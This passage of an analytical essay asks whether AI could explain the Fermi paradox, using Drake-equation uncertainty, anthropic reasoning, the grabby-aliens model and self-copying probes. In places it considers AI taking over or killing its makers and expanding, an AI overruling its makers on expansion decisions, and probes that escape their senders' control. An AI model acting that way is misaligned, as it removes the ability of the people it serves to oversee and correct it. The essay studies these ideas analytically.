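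But we do not know that there have been ten such civilisations. If no other civilisation has ever reached the stage of building AI, silence is certain. Suppose zero and ten seem equally likely beforehand. Leaving aside any evidence from our own existence, silence lowers the chance of ten to 1 in 12 with the shared, unknown p. If the alternative to zero is a million, the chance of a million falls to about one in a million. An early filter therefore explains the silence better than either kind of self-destroying AI, unless there is separate evidence that civilisations are common. Finding the ruins of ten civilisations that had built advanced AI and never left home would be such evidence. An early filter could not explain why those ten had stopped, and a common cause would be much more plausible than ten separate accidents.

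## What our own existence and an empty sky imply

Nobody has found the ruins of another civilisation, so we can't directly count how many have reached our stage. Any estimate must rely on what scientists know about planets and life, the absence of detected signals from other civilisations and, more controversially, the fact that we exist. People who weigh this evidence differently disagree about whether the absence of signals should worry us at all.

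### Ranges instead of single guesses

Most people who use the Drake equation, including Garrett, enter a single best guess for each of its seven terms. Sandberg and colleagues showed in 2018 that this alone can produce a Fermi paradox.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" starts with a made-up example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces intelligent life. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally likely. Using the middle value of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. But when a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations because a minority of very crowded galaxies offsets the empty ones.

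Real estimates vary far more. Published figures for N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, run from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg and colleagues randomly recombined the estimates behind these figures, taking, for example, the chance of life from one source and the lifespan of civilisations from another. The results gave a 30% chance that N is below 1, which in practice means we are alone in the Galaxy, and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

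Even that probably understates our ignorance about how life begins. Nobody knows how often lifeless chemicals turn into something that can evolve, how much suitable material a young planet has, or how long the right conditions last. Sandberg and colleagues estimated that these unknowns together span at least 200 orders of magnitude. When they used their own ranges for every factor, N had a mean of 27 million but a median of only 0.32. The first row of the table gives the resulting chances that we are alone, and the other rows show how different kinds of silence raise them.

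| Evidence from the sky | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have reached our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The absence of settlers affects the figures a great deal, while radio searches hardly change them. But the last row assumes that every detectable civilisation settles, so it cannot test whether something stops them all from settling. For readers who think such a common cause may exist, a reasonable figure lies somewhere between the first row and the last.

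### Why a late filter becomes unnecessary

Finding no sign of other civilisations mainly lowers our estimate of the factor we know least about. In these calculations, the median chance that life begins on a suitable planet fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on the evidence, while the median lifespan of a civilisation fell by about half at most. The chance of life can fall much further because lifespans in the model run only from 100 years to 10 billion. Even a cut from a million years to 100 would make the estimated number of civilisations only 10,000 times smaller.

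Suppose that 10^22 planets could support life but that each had only a 1 in 10^30 chance of producing a civilisation like ours. We should then expect silence even if every such civilisation expanded, so we would not need a theory of why aliens always destroy themselves to explain it.

The wide range for the origin of life is a judgement, and a chemist who thought life started easily would reject it. Sandberg and colleagues found that making life ten orders of magnitude more likely had little effect on their conclusion. It would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the steps behind us to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding independent life on Mars, which Bostrom hoped nobody would do, might narrow it that far, at least for the first step.

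Until then, the empty sky is very weak evidence about whether AI ends civilisations, so we would have to judge the danger from what AI systems do on Earth.

### Counting ourselves as evidence

Sandberg and colleagues drew no conclusion from the fact that we exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence raises the credence of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers in our position that it predicts. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates two people if it lands heads, but only one if it lands tails. If you are one of the people created and know nothing else, SIA implies that heads is twice as likely as tails. Many philosophers think the odds are still even.

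Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead*, applied the rule to the Great Filter. She imagined three planets and three stages of life, with our stage in the middle, and assumed that one planet always reaches the final stage. All three planets have observers like us if the filter comes after our stage, but only one does if it comes just before, so SIA makes the late filter three times as likely as the early one. With a realistic number of planets, the factor would be enormous.

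The next table uses 1,000 civilisations instead of three and adds a world in which AI takes over and spreads visibly.

| World | Civilisations at our stage | Credence at the start | After SIA | After seeing an empty sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter | 1 | 33.3% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Late filter that leaves nothing expanding | 1,000 | 33.3% | about 50% | 99.9% |
| Late AI takeover that expands visibly | 1,000 | 33.3% | about 50% | 0% |

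Under SIA, therefore, even a strong prior belief in an early filter offers little comfort. Someone who started out 99% sure of an early filter and gave 1% to a silent late one would end up about 91% sure of the late one. After reading Grace's argument, Hanson wrote in *Very Bad News* that he had drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity's survival and was far more eager to improve refuges.

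The takeover in AI 2027 belongs in the bottom row, so this argument gives no reason to fear it. But an AI that killed its makers and then broke down belongs in the middle row, so the argument raises the probability of that outcome as much as it raises the probability of a plague.

### Timing and the density of civilisations

*SIA wont doom you* objects that Grace's model leaves out time. We know roughly how old the universe and the Galaxy are, so the observers that count are those at our stage at about our date. A world could have 1,000 civilisations that all reach our stage now, in galaxies so far apart that no light from any expansion has had time to arrive. Each would see an empty sky, even if all of them went on to settle the stars. SIA favours this world as strongly as the one with the late filter.

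*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, a reply to Sandberg and colleagues, illustrates its argument with three possible rates at which civilisations appear: one in every 10^10, 10^20 or 10^30 stars. With 10^22 stars in view, the first rate would give a trillion civilisations, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours the second rate over the third by a factor of 10^10. The second rate gives about 100 civilisations in the observable universe, few enough that we might well have seen none. A fuller calculation finds that, on average, other civilisations will have colonised 95% of the space our descendants could reach before our descendants get there. In the discussion that followed, the author was confident only in the rougher claim that others would occupy between 30% and 95% of space if we did not expand into it.

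This does not refute Grace, because the calculation assumes that at least one civilisation in 10,000 colonises other galaxies, which excludes the severe late filter she was worried about. But it does show that SIA alone favours crowded universes, and that predicting disaster requires a further assumption.

### Doubts about SIA

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories left, one predicting a trillion times as many observers as the other, and are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because by SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Most people feel that nobody could settle a question in physics this way.

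*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* (2020) accepts this reasoning and infers that life probably spreads between stars, because universes where life spreads this way contain more observers. A commenter on Grace's *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* joked that SIA also implies a long series of civilisations in each solar system, which would be evidence for dinosaurs on the Moon.

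A conflict with observation is harder to dismiss. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* argues that, since large civilisations would contain nearly all observers, we should expect to belong to one that spans the Galaxy. We don't, so either almost no civilisation grows that large or the reasoning is mistaken. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, examined several arguments for the self-indication assumption (SIA) and found each flawed or inconclusive.

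Rejecting SIA also has a drawback. Under its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random draw from the observers who actually exist, which leads to the doomsday argument that Bailey used. We can reject both rules, but a replacement that avoids every strange result is hard to find.

### The simulation reply

In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Mark Xu drew on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman to argue from SIA against Grace's conclusion. A civilisation that spread across many galaxies could run computer simulations of people in a position like ours. Suppose we add a fourth world to the table, in which one civilisation expands and simulates a million others, each with an empty sky. Under SIA, this world gets 1,000 times the credence of the silent late filter. In Xu's own example, the simulation scenario is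 a trillion times as likely.

If we were simulated, our sky would show only what the simulators had put in it. We could not use it to work out how often civilisations outside the simulation fail, so SIA would give no strong reason to expect a late filter there. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) suggests that the self-sampling assumption may point to a simulation too, if civilisations last into the far future, when far more computing will be possible.

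Xu does not endorse SIA, and many people will see the simulation result as another reason to doubt it. But anyone who accepts a thousandfold boost for a late filter has no obvious reason to reject a larger one for simulations. They could still argue that our choices matter much more if we are not simulated, and so plan for that case. Grace's warning would then still have some value as practical advice.

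### Expansion that arrives just behind its light

The idea that an expanding civilisation would be visible assumes that someone is left to see it. Suppose that machines set out towards a star D light years away at a fraction v of the speed of light. The light from their departure arrives after D years, and they arrive after D/v years. Anyone living there has a warning of

D × (1/v − 1) years

If the expansion crossed the 100,000 light years of the Galaxy at a tenth of light speed, the warning period would last 900,000 years. It would last 100,000 years at half light speed, about 11,000 at nine-tenths and only about 100 at 0.999. Observers exist only where the expansion has not arrived, and at speeds this close to that of light, hardly any of them would live during the warning period.

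A commenter under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* concluded that an empty sky is not evidence against AI takeovers, because other civilisations' machines could already have consumed the far side of the Galaxy. *AI X risk is a possible solution to the Fermi paradox* applies the same selection effect to AI catastrophes, and adds that in an extremely large universe only an implausibly strong filter could make us the first to get this far so late.

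Another commenter replied that fast expansion does not solve the paradox, because it would have prevented our existence as surely as a slow wave would have given us a warning. For example, suppose that an expansion has started somewhere in the Galaxy every 100 million years, on average, for the past 5 billion years. Given that we are still here, the chance that we would now see one approaching is at most about one in a million, so fast expansion explains why we see none. But it does not explain why none reached us long ago, because the chance that the Galaxy would still be free is about 2 in 10^22.

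That second difficulty disappears if expansions start so rarely that most begin in distant galaxies. It is also uncertain whether anything could travel this fast. The commenters did not settle on a way for a probe travelling at 0.999 of light speed to stop, and one doubted that it would survive the dust on the way.

### The model of Hanson and colleagues

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) modelled civilisations that expand from widely separated places in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it spreads in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls and keeps them until it meets another grabby civilisation. A civilisation is quiet if it fails to expand, last or make visible changes.

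The model starts from the puzzle of why we appeared so early. If life must pass through n hard steps to become advanced, its chance of doing so on a planet rises with the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some about two thousand times as long. On these assumptions, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than about 50 billion years.

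Hanson and colleagues suggest that once grabby civilisations have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise in empty space, so everyone who sees an empty sky must live early in the universe's history. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015) had already expressed this as the rate at which civilisations like ours would otherwise appear, multiplied by the fraction of space that is still free.

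The first of the model's three parameters is the number of hard steps. As with Hanson's locks, the steps that a planet completes in time tend to be evenly spaced. Earth will have been suitable for life for about 5.4 billion years in total. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, and about 1.1 billion years remain. A typical gap of 0.4 billion years would imply about 12 hard steps, and a gap of 1.1 billion years would imply about 4. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a cautious middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

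The second parameter sets how often grabby civilisations appear. Its estimate assumes that today is a typical date for one to begin. This requires only that our place and time are not unusual among those where one could begin, not that our descendants will become grabby.

The third is the speed of expansion. In the model, grabby civilisations already control between a third and a half of space at the average date when a new one begins. If they expanded slowly, we should see huge altered regions, which would typically look much larger than the full Moon. We see none, which makes speeds below a third of light speed very unlikely. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

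### Distant neighbours and quiet ones

With these values, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the present density of galaxies, one such civilisation starts in every cube of space between about 370 million and 2.5 billion light years across. If our descendants expanded, they would meet another such civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

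This would make the Great Filter much weaker than Hanson proposed in 1998. A million galaxies of average size contain about 10^14 stars, so the chance that a star produces an expanding civilisation could be about 1 in 10^14. He had earlier set a limit of about 1 in 10^22, assuming that we would have noticed any colonisers among all the stars in view.

The result for quiet civilisations is bleaker. Let R be the number of ordinary civilisations for each one that becomes grabby, so that humanity's own chance is roughly 1 in R. Hanson and colleagues calculated how large R must be before we should expect even one other civilisation in various places, assuming that quiet ones last a million years:

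| Where we might expect one other civilisation | R must exceed about |
|---|---|
| Anywhere its light could be reaching us now | 1,000 |
| In our Galaxy, at any time in the past | 10,000 |
| In our Galaxy, active now | 10 million |

Hope of finding other civilisations in the Galaxy therefore conflicts with hope for our own future. In a Twitter poll by one of the researchers, the median answer for humanity was an R of about 2.5. Anyone who agrees should expect that no other civilisation has ever lived in the Galaxy.

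### How secure the model is

The puzzle about our date depends on assuming hard steps. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) left them out. It found that in a universe without expanders, civilisations like ours appear on average between 14.9 and 17.1 billion years after the Big Bang, with a spread of about 5 billion years either side. That makes our date of about 13.8 billion years slightly early but ordinary. Critics of the hard-steps model could accept that result and see no need for a deadline.

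Others doubt that planets around small, long-lived stars are habitable, since many of them face strong flares or always keep one side facing their star. Hanson and colleagues reply that these doubts assume life must follow a path like Earth's. An ocean world would avoid most of these problems. The reply is reasonable, but nobody has found life on an ocean world.

Ivliev questions the assumption that expansion is visible. Machines that spread without using most of a galaxy's energy would not have shown up in searches for waste heat. He thinks the model still limits how densely expanding civilisations can be distributed, but that we can learn much less from it about how they look.

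Hanson and colleagues had allowed for something similar. If the changes civilisations make are subtle, the lack of visible regions is not evidence of how fast they expand, and astronomers should look for faint circular borders across the sky. They also say their model is probably too simple. Real civilisations might stop or die in some places, and the model is less accurate if humanity is among the earliest to arise. They kept it simple because refining it would require numbers that nobody can estimate yet.

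SIA would change the fit too. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) counts only civilisations at our stage and date, in regions that no expanding civilisation has filled. Slow expansion leaves room for many more of these, so SIA favours it. In an example that Xu quotes from the paper, someone who gives equal odds to maximum speeds of 0.1 and 0.9 of light speed should become 99.9% sure of the slower one. Hanson and colleagues, by contrast, infer high speeds from the same empty sky.

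### What follows for AI

Machines that took over from their makers and expanded would be a grabby civilisation. Even if every species at our stage loses control to AI and every such AI spreads, the model predicts the sort of sky we see, provided that a species like ours arises only once in a million galaxies. Losing control to AI could then be the normal fate of intelligent species without being a filter. The expansion objection still holds if civilisations are common, since even a few expanding AIs in our Galaxy's past would probably have left us no place to evolve.

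An AI that stops expansion would instead mean a large R in the model. If AI halted all but one in 10,000 civilisations, we should expect roughly one other to have arisen in the Galaxy before us, and our own chance of expanding would be as low as theirs.

Whether to expect a large R again depends on whether one accepts SIA, which gives an R of 10,000 a thousand times the weight of an R of 10. Hanson and colleagues mention this weighting but leave it out of their estimates. Including it would bring back much of Grace's pessimism, along with the simulation problem.

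Sandberg and colleagues give at least a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, while Hanson and colleagues think other civilisations already control nearly half of the universe. Astronomers could settle the disagreement by finding a single altered region with a curved border. If they never find one, both accounts remain possible, because Hanson and colleagues' model also predicts that most civilisations see no such regions when expansion is fast enough.

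## AI that stays home or spreads unseen

An empty sky would also be unsurprising if advanced civilisations survived but stayed at home, or sent out machines too small and quiet for us to notice. AI could lead to either outcome without killing anyone. It might advise its makers against expanding or give them more worthwhile things to do near their own star, or it might cross the Galaxy in probes that weigh no more than a suitcase.

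### Popov's rational advisers

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued for the first possibility in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant in May 2026. In Ivliev's summary, civilisations become too complex for their members to plan strategically, so they hand more and more of their largest decisions to AI, which decides more rationally. If the main motives for settling the Galaxy are prestige and romance, the AI will see no point in settling it.

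The Moon landings give this some support. The United States sent people to the Moon largely to beat the Soviet Union, and stopped in 1972, a few years after winning.

But being rational means choosing good ways to reach a goal, and it doesn't settle what the goal should be. If a ruler wanted his statue on a thousand planets, a rational adviser would work out the most efficient way to put it there. Popov's argument therefore works only if people lose interest in glory once they think about it, or if an AI overrules them. In the first case people still control their planet but never leave it, while in the second they have lost control, however well the AI treats them otherwise.

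### Falling birth rates

In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (2026), Darren Dougan of the Big Questions Institute in Sydney argues that civilisations fail to expand because they run out of people. The world's fertility rate, the average number of children per woman, peaked at 5.3 in 1963 and was 2.2 by 2023. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan expects the rate to settle at about 1.35 in the 2200s, which would make each generation about 64% as large as the one before. In his model, the population falls to 10 million in 2549 and 10,000 in 3002. At a rate of 0.6, his figure for South Korea, it would fall to 10,000 by 2434.

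Dougan thinks the same would happen to other species. Any species that builds a civilisation has few predators, and it would probably learn to save its infants, prevent pregnancies and live so comfortably that children had to compete with other pleasures. He expects its machines to remain tools and to stop once nobody needs them.

This is an unusual loss of control, because each couple has the number of children it wants but nobody intends the total, much as nobody intended to warm the planet.

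The forecast assumes that low fertility lasts for a thousand years and applies to everyone. Dougan says that no advanced economy has reversed a falling fertility rate, but Israel is rich, has modern contraception and still has a rate of nearly 3. Even a small exception could change the outcome. If 10 billion people had a rate of 1.35, except for 1% whose women had three children each in every generation, that group would outnumber everyone else after six generations. The total population would by then be about 1.5 billion. By the tenth generation the group would number about 3.5 billion, and it would keep growing as long as more than 70% of its children followed the custom.

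The timing is also a problem. Ivliev guesses that in 50 to 200 years machines could run industry in space without supplies from Earth, and Dougan's model still has about 2 billion people alive in 2200. The machines would be ready centuries before humans died out, and a shrinking workforce would be a good reason to build them.

Dougan infers that machines never become conscious, because conscious machines would colonise the Galaxy and we see no sign of them. But expansion doesn't require consciousness. Trees have spread across continents without it, as far as anyone knows, and a probe would need only the ability to copy itself and instructions to keep travelling. The lack of any sign could just as well mean that nobody has ever built such a probe.

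### Turning inward or waiting for the cold

The futurist John Smart proposed in 2012 that advanced civilisations lose interest in outer space because they do better by building smaller. Computers have become faster and more efficient as engineers have packed their parts closer together. Smart extended this trend to computers almost as dense as black holes. He suggested that every sufficiently advanced civilisation ends up inside such a computer, out of contact with the rest of the universe, a process he called transcension.

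Distance is a handicap for a fast-thinking AI. A signal crosses a one-metre computer in about three billionths of a second but takes more than four years to reach the nearest other star, so an AI could do very little joint work with a copy of itself there. This is a good reason to make each computer compact, but not to build only one or to leave the matter around other stars unused. An AI could do nearly all its thinking at home and still send copies of itself elsewhere. Ivliev adds that a single disaster could destroy a civilisation that had put everything in one place.

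Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Ćirković suggested in 2017 that advanced civilisations are waiting for the universe to cool. They called this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot season. Their argument starts from a law of physics, Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information into surroundings at temperature T costs at least

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Empty space is now at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, so the minimum is about 2.6 × 10^-23 joules. In the very distant future the temperature could fall to something like 10^-30 degrees, and the same store of energy would then pay for about 10^30 times as many erasures. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible might gather its fuel early and then shut almost everything down.

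The physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel, together with Hanson, objected in 2019 that waiting helps only if a computer has to dump its disorder into the cold background of space. Today's universe is full of matter that is far from its most disordered state, and a computer can pass its disorder to that matter instead. A blank memory, for example, can take in one unwanted bit for each empty place, whatever the temperature outside. The total room for disorder ultimately limits computation, and waiting doesn't create more.

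If they are right, the main motive in the hypothesis disappears. Even if they are wrong, a civilisation saving fuel should be trying to stop stars from burning it. The Sun alone turns about 4 million tonnes of matter into light every second, and astronomers see billions of other stars shining undisturbed.

### Backups in small probes

Ivliev accepts Popov's view that AI could make civilisations less interested in prestige, but he thinks they would still have good reasons to send machines to other stars. A probe could carry scientific records, genomes and instructions for rebuilding an industry, and it could study a living planet close up. He expects this expansion to begin once AI can run, repair and extend industry away from the home planet. That threshold comes later than the one at which Garrett thinks civilisations fail.

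In March 2026 SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced a chip factory in Texas that they hope will produce a terawatt of computing capacity a year, about 80% of it for use in orbit. Ivliev treats this as an ambition rather than a prediction. Even if they succeed, a satellite that needs replacement parts from Texas would fall far short of his threshold.

He works with a 10 kg probe. Its kinetic energy is half its mass times its speed squared, so at 1% of the speed of light, or 3 million metres per second, it is

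½ × 10 × (3,000,000)² = 4.5 × 10^13 joules

This is correct, and it is surprisingly little. People use about 2 × 10^13 joules every second.

| Speed | Energy of a 10 kg probe | Time in which people use that much energy | Time to cross the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of light speed | 4.5 × 10^13 joules | about 2 seconds | 10 million years |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 × 10^15 joules | about 4 minutes | 1 million years |

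Ivliev compares the smaller figure to a few hours of output from a square kilometre of solar panels in space, which is a little optimistic. The panels would take about nine hours to produce that much energy at perfect efficiency, and more than a day at realistic efficiencies. He also leaves out the energy that the launcher wastes and the fuel for stopping. A rocket whose exhaust moved at 1% of light speed would need about 17 kg of fuel to stop a 10 kg probe travelling at that speed.

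The probe might also have to be much heavier. A NASA study from the early 1980s put the starting equipment for a self-copying factory on the Moon at about 100 tonnes, 10,000 times as much. Accelerating that mass to 1% of light speed would still take only about as much energy as people now use in six hours. If probes stopped for 10,000 years after every ten light years to build their successors, they would still cross the Galaxy in about 110 million years, roughly 1% of its age. Building a probe that can copy itself is still the harder problem.

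### When a backup is worth sending

Ivliev sums up the case for backups in a short condition:

pV > c

Here p is the chance that, within a billion years, a catastrophe destroys or resets a civilisation that has no backups, V is the value the civilisation places on its survival and knowledge, and c is the share of its energy budget that the probes would use. Because c is tiny, he concludes that almost any civilisation that cares about its future should send some probes.

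V is an amount of value and c is a fraction, so c has to be multiplied by B, the value of the whole energy budget. B must also cover the same period as p. A danger of one in a billion each year adds up to a 63% chance over a billion years, so anyone who compared a yearly p with a B covering a billion years would understate the benefit by a factor of more than 600 million.

Two important quantities are also missing. One is r, the chance that a backup works when the catastrophe comes. The other is x, the chance that the probes cause a catastrophe of their own. With these included, the condition becomes

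(pr − x)V > cB

If a civilisation uses 10^16 watts, roughly 500 times as much as humanity, and launches one 10 kg probe a year, the probes take about one part in 7 billion of its energy. That energy hardly matters, as Ivliev says. Whether the probes are worth sending depends almost entirely on whether pr, the chance that the backups save the civilisation, is larger than x, the chance that they cause a disaster. If p is 10% and r is 1%, the backups save the civilisation one time in 1,000. They are worth sending if they cause a disaster one time in 10,000, but not if they cause one time in 500. In the second case, a civilisation that valued its survival more would have more reason to keep its probes at home.

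Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that self-copying probes could spread through the Galaxy like an infection. Ivliev answers that a careful civilisation would limit the copying and keep the power to shut down every probe. That control would be hard to guarantee. He imagines 10,000 probes that each produce two or three more. After 24 doublings, there would be more than 100 billion. An order to stop would take 50,000 years to reach a probe 50,000 light years away. The senders would greatly influence the Galaxy but have very little control over what happened in most of it.

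A shared fault would also reduce r. Ivliev lists AI failures among the dangers that backups protect against, but a probe running the same AI as the home planet might fail in the same way.

### Whether every civilisation must behave alike

Popov, Dougan and Smart each describe something a civilisation might plausibly do. As with any late filter, each behaviour could explain the silence only if nearly all civilisations shared it.

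The requirement is stricter for long-lived civilisations, because they have more chances to change their minds. One that reconsidered expansion every thousand years for 10 million years would have to decide against it 10,000 times. A million such civilisations would make 10 billion decisions. If these were independent, the chance of deciding to expand could be at most about 7 in 100 billion per decision for there to be an even chance that none ever did. A civilisation can also contain groups that disagree, and one group with a working probe might be enough to start expansion.

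Physics explains better than culture why separate civilisations would make the same choice. If Smart were right about dense computers, or if waiting for the universe to cool allowed 10^30 times as much computation, civilisations that had never met might all reach the same conclusion. But they would all have to want as much computation as possible. A civilisation that wanted to study other planets would still have a reason to leave home.

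Ivliev argues against Popov that a single exception is enough to defeat an explanation that relies on every civilisation staying home. The same argument applies to quiet expansion, since one loud civilisation would also be an exception, so quietness alone cannot explain why we see nobody. Ivliev prefers a simpler answer, that no old civilisation within reach of us ever developed self-sustaining industry in space, which is an ordinary Great Filter at a particular stage. He suggests that the difficulty may lie in aligning AI, governing technology and keeping industry going off the planet, but he doesn't show that these would stop nearly every civilisation.

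However, an early exception could prevent all the later ones. If a million civilisations arise evenly over 5 billion years and one in 10,000 expands, 100 would expand, about 50 million years apart on average. If the first takes 10 million years to cross the Galaxy, it has about an 82% chance of finishing before a second starts. It could then stop every later civilisation from spreading, as Leech's unambitious AIs would have to do, and the silence would depend on the choice of one civilisation instead of a million.

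That choice would have to be peculiar, because the first arrival would need machines near almost every star to watch for rivals, yet would have to leave the stars looking natural and let species like ours evolve. This is hard to believe, but unlike most explanations for the silence, it implies there is probably something to find in the Solar System.

### What searches could find

A civilisation that uses a great deal of energy must get rid of it as heat, so a galaxy where machines captured most of the starlight would look dim in visible light and bright in infrared. Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues used NASA's WISE satellite to look for this glow in about 100,000 galaxies. They reported in 2015 that none was turning more than 85% of its starlight into infrared. About 50 were bright enough in infrared for the figure to exceed half, but dust around newly formed stars can produce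 the same glow, so none is clear evidence of such a civilisation.

This result cannot help us choose among the proposals here, because we should see no such glow today under any of them. A billion quiet machines, each running on a gigawatt, would use only about one part in 10^19 of our Galaxy's starlight.

Searches for artefacts are more useful. Paul Davies and Robert Wagner suggest looking for alien technology in photographs of the Moon, where an object can lie undisturbed for a very long time. Ivliev also suggests asteroids, stable orbits and the Trojan regions, where small bodies share a planet's path around the Sun. A confirmed artefact would show that at least one civilisation had sent machines here. That would refute his claim that no old civilisation within reach had passed his threshold, but it would fit his description of how such a civilisation would spread.

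We learn less from finding nothing, at least so far. The best photographs NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter takes from its usual orbit show details about half a metre across. A 10 kg probe might be smaller than that, and dust from meteorite impacts would slowly bury it. If we started with a 50% probability that a probe was somewhere in the Solar System, an unsuccessful search would lower it only to about 49.7% if the search had a 1% chance of finding the probe, but to about 9% if it had a 90% chance. Ivliev says that such searches remain underdeveloped, so he goes too far when he treats the present lack of artefacts as evidence even about quiet expansion.

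If a thorough search of the Solar System found no artefacts, we still would not know whether other civilisations stayed at home or never existed. To learn which, astronomers would have to detect civilisations on their own planets. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory is meant to photograph Earth-like planets directly and look for gases that living things produce. Ivliev proposes that such missions also look for artificial light on a planet's night side and for unnatural patterns of dust in orbit. Smart's hypothesis implies that a civilisation's stray radio signals stop when it turns inward, but they would also stop if it died out or switched to cables. If astronomers found several planets with industry millions of years old and still no artefacts in the Solar System, Popov's or Smart's view would look more plausible than Ivliev's, because Ivliev expects at least some old industrial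 civilisations to send probes.
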